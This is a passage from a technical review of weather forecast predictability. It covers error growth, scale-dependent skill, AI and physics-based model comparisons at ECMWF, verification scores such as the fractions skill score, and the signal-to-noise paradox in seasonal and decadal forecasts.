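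Vonich and Hakim still see the result as evidence against a two-week limit. They argue that if unobserved small-scale disturbances scrambled the large-scale flow within two weeks, no starting state should let such a coarse model follow the real atmosphere for a month. However, the fit used the ERA5 record, which contains the effects of those disturbances, so it could adjust for them in advance. Vonich and Hakim point out that the adjustable numbers amount to only 1.6% of the values they had to match, which makes a purely accidental fit less likely but does not rule out the cancelling of model errors.

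GraphCast's forecasts for the days after the fitted period are more informative, because they had not been fitted to the weather on those days. Forecasts fitted to 14 days lost their advantage over ordinary ones at around day 30, about 16 days after the fitted period ended. Those fitted to 32 days lost it at around day 37. GraphCast therefore did no better after the fitted period than the conventional limit would allow.

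A forecaster would have to find these states without observations of the weather being forecast. Weather centres already fit their models to observations in a similar way, but only to those they already have, which covered a 12-hour window in the ECMWF system that Buizza used. GraphCast's own chaos makes the task harder, since small errors doubled in about a day in Vonich and Hakim's twin experiments with it. At that rate, extending a ten-day forecast to 27.5 days through better observations alone would require starting errors nearly 200,000 times smaller.

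Part of the adjustments was similar from case to case, so forecasters might be able to use it in advance. On average, the adjustments strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other research suggests that this circulation is too weak in ERA5. When Vonich and Hakim added only the average adjustment to the ordinary starting states, the error over 30 days fell by 1–2%.

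## How forecast skill falls with lead time at different scales

Forecast errors grow gradually with lead time until the forecast is no better than the long-term average for the date. How long this takes depends on the size of the weather feature, the quantity being forecast, the place and the scoring method.

### From growing errors to falling correlation

The formula given earlier for a single forecast's mean square error, 2σ²(1 − r), comes from multiplying out the squared error. With f′ and o′ for the forecast and observed anomalies,

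(f′ − o′)² = f′² + o′² − 2f′o′.

If the model's weather varies as much as real weather, the squared forecast and observed anomalies, f′² and o′², both average σ², the climatological variance. The product f′o′ averages rσ², where r is the anomaly correlation, so the mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − r). This error exceeds σ², the error of always forecasting the climatological mean, once r falls below 0.5, and it levels off at 2σ² when r reaches zero. By then the forecast misses storms that occur and predicts storms that don't, and each kind of error contributes σ².

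Averaging an ensemble removes the invented storms. If the members differ from each other as much as they differ from the real weather, each one has its invented storms in different places, and these largely cancel. For M members, the error of the average is

MSE (ensemble mean) = σ²(1 − r)(1 + 1/M),

where r is still the correlation for a single member. With 50 members this is about half the error of a single forecast at every lead time, and it levels off just above σ². The ensemble mean achieves this by losing contrast. At long range it is close to a map of climatology, with weaker highs and lows than any real day has.

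| Correlation r of a single forecast | Its mean square error | Its RMSE, as a share of the final level | Mean square error of a large ensemble's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 σ² | 22% | 0.05 σ² |
| 0.80 | 0.40 σ² | 45% | 0.20 σ² |
| 0.64 | 0.72 σ² | 60% | 0.36 σ² |
| 0.50 | 1.00 σ² | 71% | 0.50 σ² |
| 0.19 | 1.62 σ² | 90% | 0.81 σ² |
| 0 | 2.00 σ² | 100% | 1.00 σ² |

Lorenz's equation for error growth, de/dt = ae − be², shows how quickly a forecast moves down this table. Its solution is

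e(t) = e∞ / [1 + (e∞/e₀ − 1) × exp(−at)],

where e₀ is the starting error and e∞ the final level. For 500 hPa height, take a starting error of 5 m, a final level of 100 m and a doubling time of 1.5 days, which makes a equal to 0.46 per day. The error is then 10 m after a day and a half, 57 m after a week and 98 m after 15 days. Žagar and colleagues (2017), in *Scale-dependent estimates of the growth of forecast uncertainties*, quote almost the same errors for ECMWF's forecasts in the winter of 2013–14: around 10 m, 50–60 m and 100 m.

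Since r = 1 − (e/e∞)², the correlation in this example is 0.99 on day 2, 0.88 on day 5, 0.67 on day 7, 0.29 on day 10 and 0.06 on day 14. The correlation falls little at first because an error at 10% of its final level lowers it by only 0.01. It falls fastest from roughly days 5 to 10, then declines more slowly toward zero.

### Large features outlast small ones

That curve describes the large-scale pattern of highs and lows. Žagar and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each size of feature. They took 50-member ECMWF ensemble forecasts from two weeks in May 2015, split the global wind and height fields into waves of different lengths, and used the spread between members to estimate forecast error. They counted a forecast as useful until its error reached 60% of its final level. By the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.64, close to the threshold of 0.6 that forecasters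 commonly use.

The useful range was about 7 days for storm systems and larger features, and 2–3 days for features of 1,000 km. Features smaller than 400 km had no useful range because the ensemble members already differed too much at the start. With a looser limit of 90%, equivalent to a correlation of 0.19, the range was about one day at 200 km, ten days for storm systems and two weeks for the longest waves, which span a large part of the globe.

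The small-scale figures are the least certain. They depend on the differences that ECMWF builds into the ensemble's starting states, and one of its methods for creating these differences targeted only features longer than about 1,000 km. If the starting spread at smaller scales differed from the real error, the estimated useful range would be wrong.

ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth*, a page of its user guide, gives forecasters a similar rule based on experience. Fronts and small storms are well forecast to around day 2, larger cyclones to day 4, and the long waves that set the general type of weather to day 8. The guide illustrates this with six forecasts for 24 October 2022, the earliest made six and a half days ahead. All six had a low near Ireland and a high over central Europe. The earliest also had gales over southern and north-western France, but the next two showed a weaker circulation.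 According to the guide, the earliest forecast justified predicting nothing more detailed than "windy, unsettled and cyclonic conditions".

### The forecast skill horizon

The same forecasting system has skill for three weeks or more by a looser standard. Buizza and Leutbecher measured this limit with the CRPS, using a 99% significance level, and called it the forecast skill horizon. Their 51-member ensembles ran for 32 days, on a 32 km grid for the first ten days and a 65 km grid after that. To find out how scale affects the horizon, they repeated the scoring after averaging the fields over periods of up to 16 days, and after filtering out the smaller features.

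The table gives the horizon in days. The first column of figures includes all features down to about 170 km. A ">" means the forecasts still had skill at the longest lead time that could be tested.

| Quantity | Area | Single moment | Eight-day average | Single moment, only features above about 3,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa height | North | 21–22 | 26 | 23 |
| | South | 19 | 21.5 | 21 |
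| Temperature at 1.5 km | North | 23 | >28 | >32 |
| | South | 16.5 | 25 | 23 |
| | Tropics | 22 | >28 | 26.5 |
| West–east wind at 1.5 km | North | 17 | 23 | 27.5 |
| | South | 15.5 | 20 | 19.5 |
| | Tropics | 21.5 | 26 | 25 |
| Temperature at 12 km | North | 28 | >28 | 31.5 |
| | South | 19 | 22.5 | 24.5 |
| | Tropics | 19.5 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| West–east wind at 12 km | North | 23.5 | >28 | 32 |
| | South | 21 | 27 | 23 |
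| | Tropics | 25.5 | 28 | 26.5 |

Buizza and Leutbecher summarise the skill horizon for forecasts of single moments as 16 to 23 days, although a few entries lie outside that range. Each extra day of averaging extended the horizon by about half a day. Part of this gain is an artefact of dating each average by its middle day. An eight-day average for day 20, for example, begins on day 16, when forecasts are still better. But the averages scored better than the mean score of the daily forecasts they covered, so some of the gain is real and comes from smoothing out passing storms.

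Removing small features had less effect, and raising the filter from 170 km to 670 km lengthened the horizon by a day at most. This fits the rapid loss of small-scale skill that Žagar and colleagues found. Height, temperature and wind well above the ground vary mainly at large scales, and forecasts of the small features had lost their skill long before the third week.

The horizon is the longest lead time at which a statistical test can still detect skill, which may be far too slight to act on. It also depends on the number of forecasts. For northern 500 hPa height, the horizon was 22 days with all 107 forecasts and 18.5 days with 28 of them spread over the same year, because the smaller sample is too small for the test to detect such slight skill. It was also 18.5 days with 28 winter forecasts, and 16 days with 28 summer forecasts.

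The result also depends on whether the model's average error is corrected and which years define the climatology. Correcting the error added three days to the limit for northern 500 hPa height, and moved the limit for eight-day averages of tropical temperature at 1.5 km from 6.5 days to beyond 28. The climatology came from the preceding 20 years, so a forecast that only reproduced the warming since then would also gain some skill. Buizza and Leutbecher raise this possibility but do not measure it. Beyond a month, most of the remaining skill comes from slow changes in the ocean and other parts of the climate system.

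### Height, temperature, rain and cloud

Forecasts of the weather at the ground, which are the ones most people use, lose skill sooner than forecasts of the pressure pattern 5 km up. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) track the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), ECMWF's main physics-based model. For daily rain outside the tropics, the single forecast's skill falls to 45% after three to four days, on a score that compares dry, light and heavy categories. By about day 7, the ensemble's CRPS for rain is only 10% better than climatology's. At that lead time, a single forecast of 500 hPa height with the 57 m error from the earlier example still has a skill score of about 0.35. The scores are not identical, but the gap is large, even though the rain forecast has the advantage of being an ensemble.

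Rain falls from small weather features, so rain forecasts lose skill sooner than forecasts of larger patterns. Checking a model against a rain gauge also adds error, because the gauge samples a single point while the model gives one value for a grid box of about 80 km². The two would differ even if the model were perfect. This mismatch is present at every lead time and matters most in the first days, when the forecast's own error is still small.

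Surface forecasts have also improved more slowly than forecasts higher up. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports that ECMWF's five-day errors for temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, have fallen by 40% since 1985, while five-day errors for 2 m temperature, measured against weather stations, have fallen by 25% over 30 years. The share of five-day ensemble forecasts of 2 m temperature with large errors, defined as a CRPS above 5 °C, has fallen from about 7% to 3% in 20 years.

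Forecast improvements near the ground can also fade quickly with lead time. An upgrade in November 2024 began using day and night 2 m temperature readings from weather stations in the starting state of the atmosphere, and also changed other parts of the model and its land surface. In northern winter, the upgrade improved the CRPS for 2 m temperature by 11% at day 1 but only 2% at day 10. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that rain forecasts improved by 0.5–1% and scores for cloud cover hardly changed.

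ECMWF's AI model, the AIFS, now beats the IFS on most of these measures. It has run operationally as a single forecast since February 2025 and as an ensemble since July 2025. The table combines figures from Haiden, from Haiden and colleagues, and from Haiden and Chevallier.

| Quantity | AIFS compared with the IFS |
|---|---|
| 500 hPa height, northern hemisphere | Equal skill about a third of a day further ahead |
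| 850 hPa temperature, day 5 | Error about 10% lower |
| 2 m temperature | Skill 10–15% higher |
| Rain, medium range | About 10% better, worth half a day to a day of lead time |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Equal accuracy about half a day further ahead |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | Too weak, with larger errors for the first four days |

The AI-based AIFS forecasts 2 m temperature better than the physics-based IFS even at short lead times, when its 850 hPa temperature forecasts are no better. Haiden notes that the AIFS was trained with the IFS's land-surface analysis, which may have helped it correct errors near the ground. Haiden and colleagues found that the gap between AI and physics-based forecasts tends to shrink as the physics-based models improve, unless developers retrain the AI models on recent data.

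Most of these comparisons predate the IFS version that came into use on 12 May 2026 (MET Norway, 2026). Haiden and Chevallier expected that version to improve cloud and humidity forecasts substantially. Haiden did not expect a major gain in 2 m temperature until the following version, due in 2027.

### The US Midwest and Siberia

An average over a hemisphere hides large differences between regions. Haiden compared the IFS's five-day forecasts of 2 m temperature in two continental regions during 2025, checking them against ECMWF's own analyses.

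| | US Midwest | Siberia |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of observed anomalies | 5.89 °C | 7.07 °C |
| Standard deviation of forecast anomalies | 5.72 °C | 6.55 °C |
| RMSE | 2.74 °C | 4.74 °C |
| RMSE divided by observed standard deviation | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Anomaly correlation | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Siberian temperatures vary 20% more than those in the Midwest, but the forecast error is about 70% larger, so greater variability explains only part of the difference. The error is 0.47 times the standard deviation of temperature in the Midwest and 0.67 times in Siberia, so the skill scores relative to climatology are 1 − 0.47² = 0.78 and 1 − 0.67² = 0.55. The formula √[2(1 − r)], which assumes that forecasts vary as much as real temperatures, gives relative errors of 0.49 and 0.69. These are slightly too high because the forecasts varied a little less than the real temperatures.

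Much of the difference seems to arise close to the ground. In the Midwest, errors in 2 m temperature follow errors in the air mass above more closely as lead time grows, and by day 10 the 850 hPa temperature error accounts for almost 60% of the variance in the surface error. In Siberia at short lead times, it accounts for almost none. During calm winter weather, the ground loses heat and a shallow layer of very cold air forms beneath warmer air, with little mixing between them. A model can then predict the air mass correctly and still miss the surface temperature by many degrees. The largest Siberian errors occur in winter, and the model tends to be too warm in unusually cold weather.

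When Haiden compared night-time forecasts with weather stations around the world, errors increased towards the poles, away from the oceans and in complicated terrain.

### A shower in the wrong grid cell

Forecasts are even harder to score at single points when the weather comes in small patches. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls in one grid cell and the forecast puts the same 10 mm in the cell next to it. Missing the real shower adds 10² to the squared error, and predicting rain where none fell adds another 10², for a total of 200. A forecast of no rain anywhere would have had a squared error of only 100. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast that puts a realistic shower slightly out of place scores worse than one with no shower, although most users would prefer the forecast with the shower.

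A model upgrade can make the forecast weather more realistic but worsen the score. In 2021 ECMWF revised how the IFS represents clouds and moisture. Grid boxes were then more often either fully covered by high cloud or fully clear of it, and errors in cloud cover rose. Haiden and colleagues point out that the same change improved forecasts of how much sunlight the Earth reflects and absorbs.

The fractions skill score (FSS) reduces the double penalty by comparing neighbourhoods instead of individual cells. Around each cell i, take a square of s × s cells. Let Oᵢ be the fraction of them with observed rain above some threshold, and Fᵢ the fraction with forecast rain above it. Then

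FSS = 1 − Σ(Fᵢ − Oᵢ)² / Σ(Fᵢ² + Oᵢ²).

The score is 1 when the fractions match everywhere and 0 when rain in the forecast and observations never falls in the same neighbourhood.

With a neighbourhood of one cell, the misplaced shower gives a forecast fraction of 1 in one cell and an observed fraction of 1 in the next, so both sums equal 2 and the FSS is 0.

With neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 cells, the forecast shower lies within nine different neighbourhoods and gives each a fraction of 1/9. The observed shower does the same for nine neighbourhoods centred one column over. Six neighbourhoods contain both showers and have no error. Another six contain only one of them, each with a squared error of 1/81. The FSS is

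1 − (6/81) / (18/81) = 0.67.

With 5 × 5 cells, the FSS rises to 0.80. A forecast of no rain scores 0 at every neighbourhood size, so the forecast with the misplaced shower scores higher than the dry one once the neighbourhood is larger than one cell.

A forecast with no skill can still have a high FSS. If rain exceeds the threshold in 10% of cells, scattered at random in both forecast and observations, the expected score for neighbourhoods of n cells is about 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/n). That is 0.10 for a single cell and 0.99 for 625 cells, because nearly every large neighbourhood then contains close to 10% rain. Real rain falls in clusters, so the score of a random forecast rises more slowly with neighbourhood size.

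### The tropics and the middle latitudes

*Mid-Latitude Versus Tropical Scales of Predictability and Their Implications for Forecasting* (Keane, Parker and colleagues, 2025) uses the FSS to compare daily rain forecasts in two areas at the same longitudes, one covering most of Europe and the other most of tropical Africa. It tests a seasonal forecasting system and a weather model from the UK Met Office, ECMWF's IFS, and two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, against rainfall estimates based largely on satellite data.

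For the first few days, all five systems did better in Europe than in tropical Africa. Their skill fell more slowly in tropical Africa, and after five to seven days they did better there than in Europe. The timing of this change depended only weakly on neighbourhood size, although tropical Africa's later advantage was generally greater for larger neighbourhoods.

Much of Europe's rain comes from storm systems up to thousands of kilometres wide. The Earth's rotation gives these systems some stability, and models can predict them days ahead. Near the equator, the effect of rotation is weak, and most rain comes from thunderstorms that are tens of kilometres across and develop within hours. Models can't predict individual thunderstorms far ahead, but sea surface temperature, which changes slowly, still influences how wet a large area is likely to be.

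The long-range result needs careful interpretation because Keane and colleagues defined heavy rain by a percentile of each place's own climate. A system could therefore score well in places with a pronounced wet season just by predicting the season. When they let the threshold vary through the year, scores over India fell sharply, confirming this effect, but the crossover remained. They also measured wind errors at 500 hPa as a share of their final level, which avoids the high FSS that random forecasts can get over large areas. These errors were larger in the tropics at first, but those in the middle latitudes overtook them at about seven days.

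AI and physics-based models both show this pattern, which suggests that its cause is the atmosphere rather than any particular model design. Sparse observations in the tropics probably also contribute. However, in an experiment that Keane and colleagues cite, ECMWF reran its forecasts with extra observations from a field campaign in West Africa. The extra observations improved the starting states, but their effect on the forecasts disappeared after 24 hours.

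### Why smooth forecasts score well

The double penalty also lets a forecaster lower the expected squared error by blurring the forecast. Suppose 10 mm of rain is certain to fall in one of four cells, all equally likely. A forecast of 10 mm in one cell has a squared error, summed over the cells, of 0 a quarter of the time and 200 otherwise, for an average of 150. A dry forecast always scores 100. A forecast of 2.5 mm in all four cells, a pattern that cannot occur, scores 75, the lowest of the three.

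On whole weather maps, too, multiplying all the forecast anomalies by r reduces the mean square error from 2σ²(1 − r) to σ²(1 − r²). At r = 0.5, the error falls from σ² to 0.75σ², although the forecast contains no new information about the weather. The gain is greatest for small features, whose correlation falls first, so minimising squared error removes fine detail before it weakens the larger pattern.

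Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, and ECMWF trained the single-forecast version of the AIFS, to minimise squared error, so both models can score well by blurring uncertain detail. Their forecasts resemble an ensemble average in some respects. For 500 hPa height, Haiden and colleagues found that the correlations of both models fell between those of the IFS's single forecast and its ensemble mean. Haiden measured how much successive forecasts for the same date jump back and forth. For 850 hPa temperature in the winter of 2025–26, the AIFS jumped about 20% less than the single IFS forecast, and was close to the IFS ensemble mean up to day 5. Neither result proves that the AIFS is too smooth, since a more accurate forecast would also correlate better and jump less.

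The choice of reference data can also favour smooth forecasts. In comparisons of tropical winds, each weather centre usually scores its forecasts against its own analysis. Haiden and colleagues warn that smoother analyses and forecasts can lower the RMSE in such a test. When they used weather balloon measurements instead, smoothness helped less, and ECMWF had the smallest overall error. ECMWF had not led at 850 hPa at short lead times when each centre was scored against its own analysis.

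Blurring may make tropical cyclones too weak in forecasts. The AIFS places cyclones more accurately than the IFS but underestimates their strength. Averaging over several possible positions would have this effect, and the AIFS's coarser grid is another likely cause. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes the IFS as indispensable for high-resolution fields.

Smoothing does not explain the whole advantage of AI forecasts. ECMWF trained the ensemble version of the AIFS on a form of the CRPS, which scores the full range of outcomes and does not reward making every member a blurred average. According to Haiden, this ensemble still has CRPS values up to 15% lower than the IFS ensemble for 2 m temperature and up to 10% lower for 850 hPa temperature. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues described earlier, it had too much energy at small scales, whereas smoothing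 would leave too little.

### Local detail that terrain and coasts hold in place

Some small features stay predictable for longer because the landscape fixes their position. On a calm, sunny day, for example, land warms faster than the sea and a breeze blows inland across the coast. A forecaster who can predict such a day knows roughly where the breeze will form. The breeze may be only tens of kilometres wide, but its predictability depends partly on the much larger weather pattern that allows it.

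Height above sea level is an even simpler example. When Haiden and colleagues compare temperature forecasts with weather stations, they subtract 0.65 °C for every 100 m that a station stands above the model's smoothed terrain. For a village 300 m above that terrain, the correction is about 2 °C on both day 1 and day 10. The November 2024 upgrade improved forecasts of urban temperature and wind by adding a simple representation of cities, which are another fixed feature.

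A finer grid can represent more of the landscape. ECMWF also runs a 4.4 km global version of the IFS that forecasts five days ahead, and its errors in 2 m temperature and wind are a few per cent smaller than those of the 9 km version. The AIFS has a coarser grid of 31 km, and Haiden found that its winter temperature forecasts were worse than the IFS's in areas of complex terrain, even though its average score was better.

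Terrain does not make every local forecast reliable. Adjusting temperature for height by 0.65 °C per 100 m can shift a forecast in the wrong direction on a still winter night, when cold air drains into valleys and the slopes above are warmer. ECMWF also tells forecasters that low-pressure troughs downwind of mountains, and shallow lows that form over hot land, are forecast well less consistently than other features.

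## Seasonal and decadal forecasts and the signal-to-noise paradox

At lead times too long for daily forecasts to have skill, forecasters rely on slowly changing influences such as ocean temperature, which can make a whole month or season wetter or warmer than usual.

Averaging makes these slow influences detectable. Suppose a warm tropical Pacific raises winter temperatures in a town by 0.5 °C, while single days vary around normal with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The shift is too small to matter on any one day. But if warm and cold spells last about a week, a 90-day winter contains about 13 of them, and the winter average varies by chance with a standard deviation of only 5/√13, or about 1.4 °C. The shift is about a third of that. It raises the chance of a winter in the warmest third from 33% to about 47%, so seasonal forecasts usually give probabilities.

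El Niño can last most of a year, and it moves the tropical thunderstorms whose heat influences winds far away. The Madden-Julian Oscillation, a cluster of tropical storms that travels eastwards around the globe in one to two months, has similar effects over weeks. Dry soil favours hot weather because less of the sun's energy goes into evaporating water. Winds in the tropical stratosphere reverse direction roughly every 14 months, and this cycle, the quasi-biennial oscillation, can influence winter weather below. The surface of the North Atlantic warms and cools over decades relative to the rest of the world.

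### Where monthly and seasonal forecasts have skill

Forecasters test seasonal systems on hindcasts, which are forecasts of past seasons that use only information from before each season began. Haiden and colleagues report that ECMWF's hindcasts for 1993–2016 correlate strongly with observations in much of the tropics but have mostly low or non-significant skill in Europe. Combining models from several centres adds some skill over Eurasia.

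Forecast skill in Europe also varies from year to year. A 2024 workshop report by Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues, *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts*, links most of the predictable winter signal there to El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña. Only a few winters therefore have much predictable signal. In the winter of 2024–25, the tropical Pacific had no strong influence, and ECMWF's forecast missed the pattern of warm and cold areas over North America. The table shows other forecasts from 2024 and 2025.

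| Season and area | ECMWF's seasonal forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2024 hurricane season | 23 ± 4 named storms, forecast on 1 May | 18, compared with an average of about 13 |
| South Indian Ocean, 2024–25 cyclone season | 8 ± 2 tropical storms | 13 |
| Siberia, December–February 2024–25 | Warm | Extremely warm |
| Australia, December–February 2024–25 | No sign of strong warmth | Very warm |
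| India, June–August 2025 | Cool | Cool |
| Southern Europe, June 2025 | No sign of an extreme | Extremely warm |

Most months in Europe during this period were warmer than normal, as forecast, but Haiden and colleagues attribute that to global warming. The forecasts did not reliably predict how warm a month would be and gave little sign of the few cold ones.

A common reference for forecasts a few weeks ahead is persistence, here the assumption that the weather forecast for week 2 will continue through weeks 3 and 4. In recent northern winters, ECMWF's forecasts of unusual cold 19–32 days ahead have beaten persistence by a wide margin. Much of the margin arose because persistence did badly, as these winters lacked the long-lasting high-pressure systems that hold weather in place. In hindcasts, skill for temperature in week 3 has not changed significantly in the last few years.

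AI methods compete at this range in the AI Weather Quest, which ECMWF organises. In its first competitive year, 42 teams submitted weekly forecasts of temperature, pressure and rain. MicroEnsemble, a team led by Microsoft, won the round from December 2025 to February 2026 by using AI to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. ECMWF's own team, which used a version of the AIFS, came third for forecasts three weeks ahead and fourth for four weeks ahead. It ranked highest among the teams that did not use output from a physics-based model. The announcement gives rankings but no skill scores, so it does not show how much any team improved on climatology.

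Forecasters also want to know in advance which weeks will be easier to predict. *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows* tests whether forecast errors are smaller when ensemble members agree more closely. In areas such as eastern Canada, this relationship is weak or absent even with 100 members.

### Skill from the starting state over several years

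A forecast for several years ahead can be right because the model started with the correct ocean temperatures or because it includes rising greenhouse gases. To separate these effects, Volpi, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues, in *Dependence of the climate prediction skill on spatio-temporal scales*, measured how much skill a Met Office Hadley Centre climate model gained from starting with observed conditions. They used several variants of the model with different parameter values and averaged the results over areas ranging from one grid point to the globe and periods ranging from a month to a decade.

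Outside drivers dominated temperature averaged over the globe and a decade, but the starting state improved forecasts for the globe and the tropics during the first 40 months. It also improved forecasts of regional averages for 12 months in the northern hemisphere and 20 months in the southern, but not forecasts of the average for either whole hemisphere. This is probably because regional departures partly cancel in a hemispheric average, leaving mainly the warming trend, which the model can reproduce from any starting state. The starting state made more difference in model variants with a weaker global warming trend.

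These results come from one model, but they show why a high score for decadal temperature forecasts alone does not demonstrate skill in predicting natural fluctuations. Without an observed starting state, the model's simulated rainfall correlated negatively with observations over the globe and the tropics, and adding the starting state corrected this.

### A model that predicts the real world better than itself

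To estimate how predictable a season is, researchers often treat one ensemble member as the truth and check how well the mean of the others predicts it. Real forecasts should do no better than this, since they also contain model errors. The signal-to-noise paradox is that, for winter pressure patterns over the North Atlantic, the ensemble mean of many models correlates better with the real world than with the models' own members.

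Each member's anomaly x is the sum of a signal s, which all members share, and noise n, which differs between them:

x = s + n.

If the signal accounts for a share p of a member's total variance, the mean of a very large ensemble has a correlation of √p with each member. The ratio of predictable components (RPC) compares this with r, the correlation between the ensemble mean and observations:

RPC = r / √p.

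An RPC of 1 means the real world and the model are equally predictable. Above 1, the model's signal is too weak relative to its noise, and below 1 it is too strong. If the forecast's correlation with observations is 0.6 and the signal is 10% of the model's total variance, its correlation with the members is √0.1 = 0.32 and the RPC is 0.6/0.32, or about 1.9. The forecast then accounts for 36% of the variance in the real world but only 10% in the model.

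A weak signal can still rise and fall at the right times, and correlation ignores its size. Forecasters can therefore use it, but they need many members to average away the noise. The mean of M members retains a share 1/M of the noise variance, so the signal's share of the ensemble mean's variance is

γ = Mp / [1 + (M − 1)p].

The noise reduces the correlation with observations by a factor of √γ. It also distorts estimates of the RPC. ECMWF's Roberts (2026), in *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components*, shows that the original formula, which takes the variance of the ensemble mean as the signal, gives γ times the true ratio. A 2022 version that corrects only the estimate of p gives √γ times the true ratio. Applied to the example above, his formulas give these values:

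| Ensemble members | Correlation with observations | RPC, original formula | RPC, 2022 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 1.61 | 1.75 |
| 200 | 0.59 | 1.82 | 1.86 |
| Infinitely many | 0.60 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

With ten members, the original formula would not detect the paradox. Another common formula slightly overstates it, because it compares observations with the mean of all members but each member with the mean of one fewer. Using ensemble means of the same size in both correlations removes this bias.

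### The North Atlantic Oscillation

Most of the evidence concerns the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), which is usually measured as the pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland. A large difference strengthens the westerly winds and brings mild, wet winters to northern Europe and colder, drier ones to southern Europe.

Researchers first reported the paradox in 2014, in seasonal and decadal forecasts. Weisheimer and colleagues summarise a 2018 comparison of seasonal systems, which found ratios above 1 for the winter NAO in most but not all systems. *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts* (2015) estimated the uncertainty in the seasonal results and found that the model's predictable signal was very likely weaker than the real one.

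The largest ratios come from decadal hindcasts. Smith, Scaife and colleagues (2020), in *North Atlantic climate far more predictable than models imply*, combined 169 members from 14 forecasting systems, with forecasts starting every year from 1960 to 2005. They averaged December to March over years 2 to 9 of each forecast, leaving out the first year so seasonal predictability would not inflate the result.

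The ensemble mean had a correlation of 0.48 with the observed NAO, compared with 0.1 for persistence. The RPC was 4.2, so the ensemble mean had this correlation despite having only about 1.3% of the variance of a single member. Nearly half of that variance may have been leftover noise, since averaging 169 independent members still leaves 1/169, or 0.6%, of the noise variance.

To reduce the noise further, Smith and colleagues averaged each forecast with those from the three previous years, which made 676 members. The older forecasts covered slightly different periods, but the correlation still rose to 0.79 and the RPC to 11. Individual members varied about as much as the real NAO, but too little of that variation was predictable. Smith and colleagues concluded that the models' signal was about ten times too weak. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of members,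 so extracting such a signal takes about 100 times as many members as a perfect model would need.

They also used the NAO forecast to improve predictions of rain. They first scaled up the ensemble mean NAO to a realistic size and then, for each forecast, kept the 20 of 676 members whose NAO was closest to it. The full ensemble had no significant skill for rain in northern Europe, but the average of the selected members had a correlation of 0.72. To keep the outcome being forecast from influencing the scaling, they calculated it for each forecast without using that forecast or its neighbours.

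Combining models could exaggerate the ratio if their signals differ and partly cancel. Weisheimer and colleagues consider multi-model ensembles too unreliable for diagnosing the paradox. Smith and colleagues tested a single model with 160 members, including some from earlier start dates, and found an RPC of 6.2. Random multi-model ensembles of the same size averaged 4.8, so cancellation between models does not appear to explain the high ratio.

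The short record is a bigger problem. Forecasts from 46 starting years provide few independent samples, because consecutive eight-year averages share seven years. The whole period contains fewer than seven non-overlapping eight-year averages, and the observed NAO mainly rose from the 1960s to the 1990s and then fell. Smith and colleagues allowed for the overlap by resampling forecasts in five-year blocks, but these blocks are shorter than the eight-year averages, so the test may still overstate significance.

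### How much could be chance or method

Seasonal records have more independent cases, but often still too few to estimate the RPC precisely. If the worked example came from 20 winters, the 95% confidence interval for its correlation of 0.6 would run from about 0.2 to 0.8. The RPC could then be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6, even if the model's signal were known exactly. A model with no signal-to-noise error would reach a correlation of 0.6 or more by chance in about 1 in 15 such records.

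Longer records weaken the case for a constant error. Weisheimer and colleagues report that, in hindcasts covering 110 years, parts of the winter North Atlantic had ratios above 1 late in the 20th century but not in its early or middle decades. The ratio for the NAO was not robustly above 1 in any period. A few extreme winters, mostly with a strongly negative NAO, greatly affected the estimates.

Bröcker et al. (2023), in *A statistical perspective on the signal–to–noise paradox*, go further and argue that we should expect ratios above 1 in typical seasonal systems, where both the correlation and the model's signal are small. The result seems paradoxical only if one assumes that the real world behaves like another ensemble member. Their argument explains how the ratio arises, but not why the model's signal is weak. *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox for Interannual Surface Atmospheric Temperature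 Predictions* also finds that the paradox is expected when the predicted signal is relatively weaker in models than in observations, and treats the paradox as a sign of unreliable forecasts.

The RPC uses only correlations and variances, so Bröcker and Bach (2025), in *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, developed a version that can use scores for whole probability forecasts, such as the CRPS. It compares the skill a forecast would have if its probabilities were correct with the skill it could achieve after ideal correction against observations. On artificial data, the new measures and the RPC identified the same forecasts as having a problem, but the evidence from seasonal NAO hindcasts was less clear.

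For decadal forecasts, part of the paradox may come from how researchers assemble the data. Donat, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A perfect-model perspective on the signal-to-noise paradox*, used a model to predict one of its own long simulations. Model error could not affect the result, yet the ensemble mean still predicted the long simulation better than it predicted individual members. They attribute this to joining separate forecasts into one series. In a continuous simulation, as in the real world, consecutive eight-year averages share most of their weather. In the joined series, each average comes from a new run with different noise, so a member varies more from year to year.

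Smith and colleagues joined their forecasts in this way, so the objection applies to them. However, Donat and colleagues' conference abstract doesn't give the size of the effect, which would have to be very large to account for an RPC of 11.

Yashas, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Why does the signal-to-noise paradox exist in seasonal climate predictability?*, examine the paradox in the tropics and subtropics. They question the usual practice of estimating predictability from how well a model predicts its own simulations, because it assumes that errors come only from the starting state. The resulting limit on predictability is wrong wherever real forecasts beat it.

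### Why models might respond too weakly

If at least part of the paradox is real, the models weaken predictable signals before they reach the North Atlantic or let them fade too soon. Seasonal models seem to pass tropical influences to higher latitudes too weakly. This happens even in runs that use observed sea temperatures, so errors in predicting the ocean cannot be the whole cause. The quasi-biennial oscillation also has too little effect on the NAO in seasonal forecasts. When researchers strengthened this link statistically, the signal-to-noise problem disappeared. O'Reilly (2025) notes in *Signal-to-noise errors in early winter Euro-Atlantic predictions* that the reason for the weak links in early winter remains unclear.

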